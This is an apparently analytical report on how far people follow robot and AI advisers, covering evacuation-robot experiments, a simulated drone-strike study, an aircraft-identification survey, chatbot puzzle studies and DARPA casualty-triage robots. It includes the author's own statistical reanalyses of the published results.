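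Virtual evacuation experiments are useful only if people behave in a headset as they would in a building. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* tested this by repeating a physical evacuation experiment in a matching virtual building. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit, although familiar ones were nearby.

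The study found that exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot closely matched between the real and virtual buildings. The abstract gives no figures for these matches, but it reports that a model built from the virtual data predicted the paths of real evacuees with an average error of 0.42 centimetres.

The robot made no earlier mistakes in the procedure, so the match supports using VR to study whether people follow a guide to an unfamiliar exit, but provides weaker support for using it to study a guide that has already failed. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar physical experiment, in which a smoke alarm went off around 112 people who were not expecting one, some alone and some in groups.

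A close match between behaviour in the headset and in the physical building could mean that a good headset produces the behaviour of a real emergency. It could also mean that people in the building did not feel in much danger, since they behaved like people in the headset, who knew that nothing could burn them. An alarm in the middle of a university experiment with robots might make anyone a little suspicious. A comparison with behaviour in a real fire would show which explanation is right, but researchers cannot ethically set one.

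VR allows tests in places where a mock evacuation would be impossible. In *Robot Guided Emergency Evacuation from a Simulated Space Station*, all nine participants wore headsets and followed an Astrobee, a small free-flying robot, to an escape module on a simulated International Space Station. The sample is too small to give a useful estimate of how many people would refuse. Even if a quarter of people would refuse, a group of nine would all follow the robot about one time in 13.

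Wagner argues in his review that researchers cannot assume laboratory findings will carry over to a real emergency, and that a wrong assumption could endanger evacuees. He wants experiments with real robots in real buildings to back up simulations. The people in those buildings would still be mostly civilians, and none of the experiments here tested soldiers. Training might make soldiers quicker to obey a voice that sounds official, but experience with robots that lose their link or hit mines might make them slower.

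### People who do not follow

Not every experiment has found full compliance. Wagner's review describes an experiment by Boukas and colleagues, who were not part of his group, in which a physical robot guided people during a simulated evacuation. Evacuation times improved, but the robot got only about 12% of the evacuees to follow it. In 2021 Wagner knew of no other test of a physical evacuation robot with human participants by anyone outside his group. Much of the evidence that people follow robots too readily therefore comes from one circle of researchers.

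The two results do not directly contradict each other, because a person alone with a lit-up robot has few other sources of guidance, whereas someone in a crowd can copy the people around him. Knowing how many of the other 88% noticed the robot would also help, since people who walked past without seeing it were not showing distrust.

Failing to follow a robot can be as dangerous as following it too readily. Wagner notes that six hours into the evacuation after the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, rescuers could still find people at their desks. GTRI adds that people in emergencies sometimes ignore a nearby exit because they prefer the entrance they know. A robot that got such people to set aside their inclinations, leave early and head for the nearest safe exit would save lives. The robot at Georgia Tech moved 26 people away from a familiar door, which would have been a success if that door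 had led to the fire.

How a robot gives directions also affects how many people follow them. In one simple design, several stationary robots each point people to the next. Wagner warns that evacuees may be unable to see the next robot and become confused, particularly in smoke or winding corridors. In the simulated evacuations of *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020), a robot that led people all the way guided them better than a series of robots that directed them from one robot to the next. However, a single escort may be slow or unable to climb stairs.

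### A guide that admitted getting lost

By 2026 Colin Holbrook's group at the University of California, Merced, had turned its plans for VR into a much larger study, led by Holbrook and Tyler Marghetis and published in *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans*. The study combined the two situations that had given opposite results. The robot made mistakes first, as at Georgia Tech, and the emergency then took place in a simulation, as in the online maze.

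The fullest press account is *За роботом хоть в огонь*, a Russian news report in Подмосковье сегодня that relays the technology site Gadget Review. According to the report, 298 students toured a virtual building with a robot guide. The robot lost its way twice and admitted its mistake each time. Then either a fire broke out or a gunman started shooting. The researchers added the smell of smoke and a heater to make the fire more convincing.

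Of the participants who received dangerous directions from the robot, 59% followed it. 홍 (2026) reports in the Korean news article *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* that they passed an emergency exit because of the robot's guidance. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* also puts the share at nearly three in five.

Unlike the Georgia Tech experiment, the study included a comparison in which the researchers switched the robot off and participants looked for a way out by themselves. This strengthens the case that people who followed the robot went the wrong way because of its directions and not because the building was confusing. The danger was also clearer than the smoke in the Georgia Tech hallway. Anyone who passes an exit and walks towards flames has fairly strong evidence that the guide is wrong, so following it comes closer to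 deference in the strict sense.

The 59% is well below the 26 out of 26 at Georgia Tech, and not far from the 52% of players who went back to a faulty robot in the pretend emergency. The robot's two admitted errors and the open exit might explain why more people refused than at Georgia Tech. The headset might also explain it, since people who know the fire is virtual can safely try their own route. But knowing this might equally increase compliance, because following a robot into virtual flames is also safe. A study with only virtual danger cannot show which effect is larger. The robot's admissions may also have helped it keep followers, which tests of trust repair could examine.

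All 298 participants were students, as were most of those at Georgia Tech, which seriously limits any claim about the general population. Young students may be more used than older people to machine guidance and to taking part in experiments. Still, with a sample this large, the finding that people follow a faulty robot is very unlikely to come from just a few unusual sessions.

### Whether people follow a humanlike robot more readily

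In the Merced study, according to Подмосковье сегодня, 69% of participants followed the most humanlike robot, which gestured a lot, compared with 46–49% for less humanlike machines. Following the robot was linked more closely to liking it than to thinking it was intelligent, which counts against the idea that people obey a guide mainly because they believe it is competent. But if the researchers asked about liking after the emergency, some people may have reported liking the robot because they had just chosen to follow it.

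The gap of roughly 20 percentage points is large enough to matter in a rescue, but its reliability depends on the group sizes. With 50 people per group, a gap between 69% and 48% would arise by chance about one time in 30 if likeness made no difference. With larger groups, chance would be a much less plausible explanation. If the groups were equal, the three percentages would also average 55%, not 59%. Either the humanlike robot guided at least about half of the participants, or the study included a condition that the press accounts leave out.

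The comparison also mixes appearance with behaviour. The most humanlike robot moved its hands more, and a clear gesture shows a frightened person where to go even if the robot making it doesn't look human. Testing a humanlike robot that stands still and a plain one that gestures well would help separate the two effects.

Other work finds smaller effects or opposite ones. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulation of drone strikes and found that people trusted the most humanlike robot only modestly more than the least humanlike one. Giving the robot a physical body had no effect. Scott-Sharoni's experiments at Georgia Tech found that people complied more with agents that sounded robotic. An agent's way of speaking differs from its body and gestures, so both findings could hold. A mechanical voice might suggest that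 the agent is reporting data, while a moving body might hold people's attention in a burning corridor. This is a guess, but it shows why "humanlike" is too broad a category for a designer to act on.

A robot can also lose influence because it is expressive. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) describe their *Science Robotics* study in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*. An Israeli news report, סרוגים's *הבעות פנים ברובוטים*, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. Fifty adults each spent about two and a half hours with one of two versions of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A hidden person operated both versions from a fixed script. One version made eye contact, nodded, gestured and said things like "uh-huh". The other said the same words while barely moving.

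The robot made no mistakes in the first two sessions, so that people could come to trust it. In the third it gave irrelevant answers, interrupted people, reasoned badly and kept asking them to repeat themselves. After that, the expressive robot's influence on people's decisions fell by more than half. The more engaging robot "had the most to lose", according to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*. Brain scans showed that areas involved in judging other people's intentions responded more strongly when the expressive robot made mistakes, but not when the still one made the same mistakes. The researchers concluded that people took the expressive robot's errors as a personal breach of trust and the still robot's as a technical fault.

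This is compatible with the Merced result, in which the humanlike robot had also made mistakes and still had the most followers. The Pepper study measured how much influence a robot lost, while the Merced percentages show how much each robot had left. Suppose, using invented starting figures, that 95% of people would have followed the humanlike robot before any mistakes and 55% the plain one. If those shares then fell to 69% and 48%, the humanlike robot would have lost far more followers and still have kept the larger share. To find the real starting figures, the Merced researchers would need a group that met each robot without seeing it make mistakes.

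The robots also made different kinds of mistakes. Interrupting someone is ruder than taking a wrong turn, and the Merced robot acknowledged its wrong turns. Pepper's listeners also had time to reflect because they faced no fire or gunman. An expressive rescue robot could therefore keep its followers after a navigation error but lose them by interrupting a casualty who is trying to say where he is hurt.

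A robot does not need to look human for people to obey it. The one that all 26 people followed at Georgia Tech had a sign, lights and a pair of pointing arms, and an Astrobee looks nothing like a person. Where human likeness does increase compliance, its value depends on how often the robot is right. Suppose likeness raises the share of instructions that people follow from 48% to 69%, whether the instructions are right or wrong. If the robot is right 90% of the time, people would follow about 19 more correct instructions and two more wrong ones for every 100 it gives. If it is right only 40% of the time, they would follow about eight more correct ones and 13 more wrong ones.

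## Experiments in which a machine advises on the use of force

RAND found that when ground robots in Ukraine did anything by themselves, it was usually a single function, such as highlighting enemy positions. The operator then has to decide whether to believe the label. An operator who accepts a wrong one may kill people who had no part in the decision, whereas an evacuee who follows a lost robot mostly endangers himself.

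Researchers cannot use live weapons to test whether people defer to a machine's advice on force, so they have used simulations, surveys and puzzles. These can measure deference more precisely than a mock fire emergency, because researchers can record what someone thought before the machine gave its advice. But they are further removed from real danger.

### A simulated drone strike

Holbrook and colleagues compared humanlike and plain robots in their drone simulation, but they mainly wanted to know how often people would change a life-or-death decision because of a machine's random advice.

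Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. The researchers told them that any enemies they spared would go on to harm civilians, so refusing to fire at anyone was not a safe choice. The robot introduced itself and said that it could process images but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were up to the participant.

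In each of the 12 trials, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings appeared one after another for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said, with no time limit, whether it had shown enemies or allies, and rated his confidence from 0 to 100.

The robot then agreed with the participant in half the trials and disagreed in the rest, regardless of which answer was right. The participant judged the photograph and rated his confidence again. After one more comment from the robot, he chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The researchers never told participants whether they had been right.

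Experiment 1 used 135 undergraduates in a laboratory. Experiment 2 used 423 American adults online, with an average age of 42.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about force reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
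| Second answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The reversal figures are percentages of cases, although press reports have presented them as percentages of people. Participants in Experiment 1 each faced six disagreements and, on average, reversed their decision in 3.5 of them. This could mean that nearly everyone reversed about half the time, or that some people always did and others hardly ever did. An army would want to know which, since screening or retraining a few very compliant operators would be easier than changing everyone.

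Accuracy fell to 53.8% only in trials where the robot disagreed. When it agreed, people kept almost all their answers and stayed about 72% accurate. Over all 12 trials, accuracy therefore fell about half as far, to about 63%. In its press release on the study, UC Merced said that participants' final choices fell from about 70% right to about 50%, which is true only of the trials where the robot disagreed.

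### How many right answers people gave up

The published averages for Experiment 1 are enough to estimate how well people chose when to give way. Let a be the share of right first answers that they reversed and b the share of wrong ones. The advice was random, so first answers should have been about as accurate before a disagreement as before an agreement. Then:

0.721a + 0.279b = 0.583 (all reversals)

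0.721(1 − a) + 0.279b = 0.538 (right answers at the end)

The solution is a = 0.53 and b = 0.72. In 100 disagreements, people started with 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones. They gave up 38 of the right answers and corrected 20 of the wrong ones, which left 54 right.

The participants did better than someone who reversed the same number of answers at random, who would have ended with only 46 right. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to make up for listening to random advice. A robot that gives random advice to someone who is right 72% of the time will be right in only 28% of their disagreements, so the participants would have done best to ignore it.

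The participants could not have known that. The table below shows what the same habits would have produced with robots of different quality, assuming that people still reversed 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones when the robot disagreed. The assumption is reasonable for a short task without feedback, because participants would have had no way to tell how good their robot was.

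| Robot's accuracy | Person ignores the robot | Person reverses as in Experiment 1 | Person always follows the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72% | 63% | 50% |
| 66% | 72% | 72% | 66% |
| 80% | 72% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 86% | 90% |

If the robot had been right 90% of the time, the behaviour that Holbrook and colleagues call overtrust would have raised accuracy by 14 points, and an investigator might even have complained that people trusted the robot too little. The experiment shows overtrust, but not that people were foolish to rely on the robot given what they knew.

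Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants might reasonably have inferred that the robot was faulty, since it disagreed with them half the time and had admitted it could be wrong. But that much disagreement is weaker evidence of a fault than it seems. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about four of 12 trials on average, and would have about a one in six chance of disagreeing in six or more. Participants who thought they were nearly guessing would have even less reason for suspicion, because they would expect even a perfect robot to contradict them almost half the time. In Experiment 1, average confidence in first answers was only 55 out of 100.

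The same calculation for Experiment 2 implies that people gave up 70% of their right answers but only 62% of their wrong ones. This conflicts with the paper's statistical model, in which people were less likely to reverse a right answer. If they had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, they would have ended with about 45% right, not 41.3%. The results would be consistent only if at least 75% of first answers had been right in the trials where the adviser disagreed, which is very unlikely because the advice was random and 65% of first answers were right overall. One of the averages may have been calculated on a different set of trials. Experiment 2 therefore confirms that people often give way to a random adviser, but its figures are a poor basis for estimating how well they chose when to give way.

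### Why people gave way

People who were less confident changed their answers more often after a disagreement. In Experiment 1, initial confidence averaged 66 among people who kept their answer and 49 among those who changed it. Changing an answer more readily when unsure is sensible if people tend to be more accurate when they are more confident.

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed their decisions more often in both experiments. In Experiment 2, participants also rated how well the robot and they themselves could do the task, giving the robot an average of 3.8 out of 5 and themselves 2.9. These results support the explanation that people follow a machine because they believe it is competent. However, participants gave the ratings after the task, so those who had deferred to the robot may have rated it as intelligent partly to justify doing so.

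Participants' confidence after reversing their decisions doesn't suggest much conviction. It barely changed in Experiment 1, from 49 to 48, and rose from 50 to 54 in Experiment 2. When they and the robot disagreed, they seem to have considered each about equally likely to be right, which is roughly what they should have done if they thought the robot was about as accurate as they were.

When the robot agreed with them, people became about 16 points more confident in both experiments, although its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. An operator who gains confidence this way may be less willing to stop an attack when new information arrives, but the experiments did not test that.

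People were also more easily persuaded not to kill than to kill. According to the paper's statistical models, the odds that they would reverse a decision about force were a little over twice as high when they had first answered "enemy" as when they had first answered "ally". Holbrook and colleagues infer that real operators might be less susceptible to bad advice to harm people than to bad advice to hold back. But nobody in the simulation was under attack. The difference could disappear or reverse for a soldier who thinks the people in a building are about to shoot at him, because he has a strong reason to believe a robot that labels them as enemies.

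The robot's form made little difference. In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking box with cameras disagreed, and 65.1% when the same box showed its answer as text. The text result is relevant to targeting software, which usually presents its output on a screen.

### How close the task was to targeting

The researchers say they wanted people to feel that a great deal was at stake while they were unsure of the answer, and did not mean the task to model real target identification. The task was in effect a memory test. Nothing about a building showed whether enemies were inside, and participants had to remember which arbitrary symbol had appeared on it for two-thirds of a second.

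The memory task could have made deference look more attractive than it would be in the field. A working camera and computer should remember eight symbols almost perfectly, so an ordinary person had good reason to expect the robot to do better. But telling a fighter from a farmer in a blurred image depends on context that an operator may know and the software may not, such as whether people in that village usually gather at that hour. An experienced operator may defer less in such a case, or may defer more because he has seen the software work well on other targets.

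The researchers deliberately gave no feedback, since people often have to act before they can learn the truth. But over months, a crew hears about some of its machine's mistakes, and the participants had no such history to draw on. They were also untrained, and the researchers concede that the task was not especially stressful. The researchers call for tests on people with relevant experience, such as soldiers, police officers and emergency medics. Training alone may not be enough. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and their cases include air-defence incidents in the US Army and Navy.

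Like the mock fire at Georgia Tech, the experiment had no human adviser for comparison. If people would have deferred to a human just as often, replacing the robot with a human analyst would not reduce this deference.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024) included human advisers. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of adults in each country, except in Russia and China, where they covered only city dwellers.

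Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They did five practice rounds, with feedback and no time limit, then ten test rounds in which some or all of the aircraft's identifying features were hidden and they had ten or seven seconds to answer. In most test rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and respondents could keep or change their own. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

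Respondents in the aircraft survey changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, while the 58% reported for the drone simulation covers only disagreements. The results are closer when measured the same way. Participants in Holbrook's first experiment changed about 30% of their answers over all trials, including those in which the robot agreed. If the advisers in the aircraft survey disagreed in half the rounds, as random advice would, and people rarely switched after an adviser agreed with them, then respondents gave way in about 46% of disagreements.

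Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They scored each respondent on familiarity with AI, experience of using it or of programming, and two factual questions. The predicted chance of switching after advice from an AI was 20% for people with the lowest scores, 25% for those with somewhat higher scores, and 16% for those with the highest. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and people with a lot of knowledge judge it better.

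The fall at the top of the scale is less certain than the rest of the curve. The average score was 0.23 and the highest was 0.86, more than four standard deviations above the average, so very few respondents were probably near the top. Only 25 of about 9,000 people answered both factual questions completely correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also did not assign people to learn about AI, so those who had may differ from the others in education, occupation or general confidence. They controlled for education, age and several other differences, but could not control for every difference.

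Switching less is not necessarily better, either, because following random advice doesn't make someone who is guessing less accurate on average. The advice was right half the time, and respondents averaged only 2.65 right answers out of five during practice, when they could see the aircraft clearly and had unlimited time. Random guessing would average 2.5.

Whether a switch corrected or introduced a mistake is a better sign of judgement than the overall rate of switching, and more useful to an army. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This suggests that knowing more about AI may help people choose which advice to accept, but it doesn't show that a training course would produce the same improvement.

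Respondents switched most often when the adviser was a fully tested and trained human analyst. When the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to switch for an AI than for a human. So people deferred to other people about as readily as to machines, and some of the deference in the drone simulation may also have had little to do with the adviser being a robot.

Respondents were only about two percentage points more likely to switch when the AI was described as extensively tested than when it was described as still being tested. The description hardly affected people who generally distrusted AI, but it did affect those with more trust in AI. A label warning that a targeting system is unproven may therefore have little effect on what its operators do, and a certificate of good performance may fail to persuade the soldiers who are most reluctant to use it.

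Horowitz and Kahn argue that the general public is a fair substitute for the military here, because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there is no reason to expect them to do it differently. The practice scores are evidence against this. Respondents who got every practice aircraft right switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. A trained observer who is right 90% of the time has much more reason to resist bad advice than a member of the public who is guessing, even if both think about AI in the same way. Horowitz and Kahn also call for research on people directly involved in national security.

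### What a time limit does

Weapons operators may have only seconds to act, and people commonly assume that this time pressure makes operators defer more. The drone simulation can't test this because participants could take as long as they liked to answer. In the aircraft survey, people switched three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds had a shorter time limit, but they also hid more of the aircraft and always came last, so any of these changes could explain the increase.

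Shaw and Nave, the Wharton academics behind the term "cognitive surrender", tested time pressure directly in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). Their participants worked on seven problems that tempt people into a quick but wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

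Participants could consult a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, next to each problem. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. In the first study, which had 359 participants and no time limit, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. They consulted it on slightly more than half the problems and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

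In the second study, 485 participants had either 30 seconds per problem or as long as they wanted. Shaw and Nave counted unanswered problems as wrong. In the table, "regular users" are people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed the chatbot when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
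| Regular users right when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| Regular users right when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

The time limit made people worse at the problems, but it didn't make them follow bad advice more often. They followed good advice less often, perhaps partly because some ran out of time to read the chatbot's reply and type an answer. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well people distinguished good advice from bad.

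Gupta (2026) draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same research in a student newspaper opinion article, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*. Gupta writes that the 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" of people giving in to a faulty AI instead of overruling it, and treats this as a warning about human control of weapons.

The number comes from Shaw and Nave's combined analysis of their three studies. They divided the cases in which someone consulted a faulty chatbot into three groups: the person followed it, rejected it and got the right answer, or rejected it and still got the problem wrong. Under the time limit, the shares were about 80%, 6% and 14%. The changes that Shaw and Nave report imply shares of about 76%, 18% and 6% without the limit.

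The tripling appears only in the ratio of people who followed the chatbot to people who correctly rejected it, which rose from about 4 to about 13 under time pressure. The odds of following the chatbot rather than rejecting it, rightly or wrongly, rose by only about a quarter. Time pressure mostly replaced correct rejections with incorrect ones. The estimated tripling is also very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03, almost no effect, to 9.88.

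This distinction matters for decisions about force. If the only options are "enemy" and "ally", anyone who rejects a wrong answer must choose the right one, so the incorrect rejections behind most of the tripling cannot happen. For that choice, the more relevant measure is how often people followed the faulty chatbot, which hardly changed. In a task with many possible answers, such as choosing a safe route for a casualty robot, a hurried operator could well reject one bad route and pick another.

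### From puzzles to combat

The Wharton studies also overstate deference by counting everyone who gave the faulty chatbot's answer. People were already tempted to give that answer, so many of them would have made the same mistake alone. More than half the answers from people without the chatbot were wrong. In the first study, access to a faulty chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points across all the problems. If it affected only the people who consulted it, and they were otherwise as able as everyone else, it lowered their accuracy by about 27 points. Of every 100 people who consulted a faulty chatbot, about 80 gave its answer, but on those assumptions only about 27 of those 80 would have been right without it.

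A better comparison with combat would be an operator who glances at a shape in the trees, thinks it looks like a rifle, and stops looking because the software also labels it a rifle. This is closer to automation bias than to deference, but it could be just as deadly, and it would leave no sign of disagreement in a log.

Several other differences limit how far results from the puzzles apply to combat. A wrong answer had little consequence for participants, who chose for themselves whether to ask for advice and could check its written explanation if they had time. Solving a word problem also takes deliberate reasoning, while a trained person may recognise a vehicle or a uniform in less than a second, so thirty seconds is short for a word problem but quite generous for recognition. Shaw and Nave say that their controlled setting may limit how well the results apply to the real world, and they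 ask for tests with other kinds of task.

A third study suggests that people's tendency to follow bad advice can change. Shaw and Nave paid some of their 450 participants for each right answer and told them immediately whether they had been correct. Those participants rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Because the same people received both the money and the feedback, the study can't show which one helped. If the improvement came mostly from the feedback, the result gives little reassurance about an operator who may never find out who was in the building.

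Time pressure makes people less accurate by themselves, and of the findings about time pressure, this is the most likely to hold outside the experiments. It lowers the accuracy that a machine needs to be worth following, provided the machine does not also become less accurate when time is short. An operator with three seconds to identify an incoming drone may be right to rely on software that he should overrule if he had a minute. Distrust can therefore do the most harm when time is shortest, and so can trust in a machine that has stopped working properly.

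None of these experiments tested a machine that acts unless someone stops it. With such a machine, an operator who runs out of time can appear to have deferred to it. Participants in the drone simulation had to choose between firing and withdrawing, and a puzzle left unanswered when time ran out counted as wrong. To measure how often hesitation is mistaken for trust, researchers would need to give trained operators the same advice and deadline with two simulated weapons, one that fires unless they veto the shot and one that waits for their approval. They would also need to record what the operators believed before they received the advice.

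## Trials of triage machines with medics and rescue crews

Medics usually examine casualties soon after a triage robot has advised on them, so the robot's mistakes should be easier to catch than a wrong label on an aerial photograph. But medics can catch a mistake only if they reach the casualty in time, which depends partly on the robot's advice.

### How RoboScout sorts casualties

RoboScout is a system of drones and four-legged robots from the University of Maryland. Its team built it for the Triage Challenge, a three-year competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. Unlike the evacuation robots in Ukraine, it does not carry people.

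Tucker (2026) describes a rehearsal in Lorton, Virginia, with a staged 13-vehicle pileup. Most of the roughly two dozen simulated casualties were volunteers in stage blood, and two were talking manikins. Two drones and three robots worked through the site for about ten minutes before two medics went in.

The drones photograph the area and map where people are lying. A robot then walks up to each person to check what a drone can't, which the RoboScout team lists as the ability to move, severe haemorrhage, respiratory distress and alertness. UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, a Polish summary of an Ars Technica report, explains how the robots take vital signs without touching anyone. One camera detects slight colour changes in the face to estimate heart rate, and a 3D camera tracks the chest to measure breathing. The robot can also talk with casualties using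 a large language model, and it asks them to move their arms.

In WTOP News' *Can AI turn a robot dog into a first responder?* (2025), team leader Derek Paley describes an "inference engine" that combines evidence from several robots and sensors into each assessment. Each assessment appears on the medic's screen as a coloured pin on a map. In Lorton, red meant high need, yellow meant lower need and black meant dead. The medics used these pins to divide up their first patients before they ran onto the course.

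Errors can enter at every step.

| Step | Possible error | Could the medic notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people | Nobody detects a man under a truck | Only by hearing him or coming across him, since he has no pin |
| Finding people | A pin marks a spot where nobody is lying | Yes, on arrival, after a wasted run |
| Vital signs | Dust or a covered face spoils the reading | Yes, by taking the pulse, but not from the map |
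| Conversation | A deafened casualty doesn't answer and gets a low alertness rating | Yes, by examining him |
| Injuries | Clothing hides a wound | Yes, after cutting the clothing away |
| Combining the evidence | The software misses internal bleeding | With difficulty, even in person |
| Priority | The pin is red but should be yellow | Yes, on arrival |
| Priority | The pin is yellow or black but should be red | Perhaps only when it is too late |
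| Time | The casualty gets worse after the robot has left | Only if a robot or a medic goes back |

Some of these conditions are common in the competition. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes field tests with 20 casualties in which fog, dust and obstacles interfered with the sensors. Several kinds of sensor help because radar may work where a camera can't see. But a mistake in the software that combines their readings could affect every casualty on the map.

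Medics will discover false alarms far more often than missed urgent cases. Suppose that 20 of 100 casualties need immediate care, and the system gives 18 of them red pins and the other two yellow. It also gives red pins to eight of the remaining 80 by mistake. Medics who go to the 26 red pins first will find all eight false alarms but neither of the urgent casualties marked yellow. After a few incidents like this, they might well decide that the system is overcautious, even though it leaves one in ten urgent casualties waiting.

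DARPA (2026) expects that, with triage robots, only priority casualties will need a hands-on examination during the first sorting, rather than all casualties. This would save time, but it would also remove the examination most likely to reveal that a casualty was wrongly marked with a yellow pin. In the formula for partial checking, the share of outputs that somebody actually checks would be lowest for the most dangerous errors.

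In Lorton, a female manikin called Tammy had lost an arm above the wrist. When James Martin, one of the medics, cut off her clothes to treat the arm, blood spurted from her upper thigh. Tucker doesn't mention whether the robots had flagged the thigh wound. The missing arm was reason enough to hurry to her, but a casualty with only the hidden wound might have been given a yellow pin and waited. Photographs help medics catch some of these mistakes, and Martin called the live pictures "game-changing". But they don't show what is under clothing, and at least one pin appeared on his map before its pictures did.

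### The Triage Challenge and its final

For the first two years, the competition mainly tested the machines by themselves. Teams sent their assessments to DARPA for scoring, but *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that the same reports could have gone to first responders.

Results varied widely between scenarios. In DARPA's 2025 *Systems Competition*, DART came first with 728 points and RoboScout second with 630, after penalties for wrong reports. DART scored 536 points in one scenario and 192 in the other, where three other teams beat it. A medic who had seen only the first run would have expected too much of it in the second. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) covers only the two scenarios in which its system ran stably and leaves out an aeroplane-crash scenario.

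Fourteen teams were due to compete in the final, held at a Texas training ground called Disaster City in November 2026. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the final describes four separate tests, or "gates". Robots had 15 minutes to find casualties and five minutes to identify the severely injured. They then reported injuries, alertness and evacuation priority, and in an optional test they measured heart and breathing rates. False alarms cost points in the search. Teams that passed with full autonomy could go on to work with medics, and DARPA scored that stage as follows:

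| What DARPA measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured people whom medics treated before they "died" | 20% |
| Fast, accurate location by the machines | 25% |
| Fast, accurate first triage by the machines | 25% |
| Correct evacuation priority after assessment and treatment | 15% |
| Correct choice of people for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

RoboScout won the $1.5 million first prize, ahead of DART, and a smaller award for measuring vital signs (Herschbach, 2026, *UMD’s Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…*). According to UA.News, RoboScout and its medics found every casualty, while medics working without robots found about half. The team also identified three people who had seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. A hurried medic is most likely to leave such casualties for later, so this may be the system's most valuable result. Knowing how many casualties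 had such bleeding would show whether the team found them all.

Neither account lists the injuries that RoboScout or the other teams missed. Readers can't infer them from the combined score either, because a team can make up for a missed haemorrhage by finding people faster. Earlier scoring had a similar weakness. Under the criteria in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, a correct report on severe haemorrhage earned four points if it came early enough for treatment to prevent death, and two if it came later. A wrong report earned nothing, whether it missed a real haemorrhage or described one that didn't exist, even though missing a real one is far worse for the patient.

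Stephen Winchell, DARPA's director, said the event had "decisively proven" the superiority of teams of humans and machines. The comparison with unaided medics supports this claim for finding people, but the accounts give no comparison for judging injuries. They also don't report how often medics followed or overruled the system's wrong priorities, so it is unclear whether the medics trusted the system too much or too little.

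UA.News reports that the RoboScout team steered its robots manually for almost 40% of each run. DARPA gave 15 bonus points to teams whose machines ran autonomously for at least 60% of a scenario, so RoboScout seems to have used nearly all the manual control the bonus allowed. Its success with medics is therefore evidence for a mixture of autonomy and remote control, and an army without skilled operators might get worse results from the robots.

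The use of simulated casualties is a further limitation. Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme, said that teams trained their models mostly in simulated conditions, so they still need to check them on data from real trauma patients. Actors can imitate some signs of injury, but they can't lower their blood pressure at will. DVIDS, the US military's news service, also describes a three-day Army trial of triage technology with soldiers in Poland in May 2026. The trial took place in field conditions, so it could test equipment and procedures, but not performance on real injuries.

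### Delegating to someone with the same priorities

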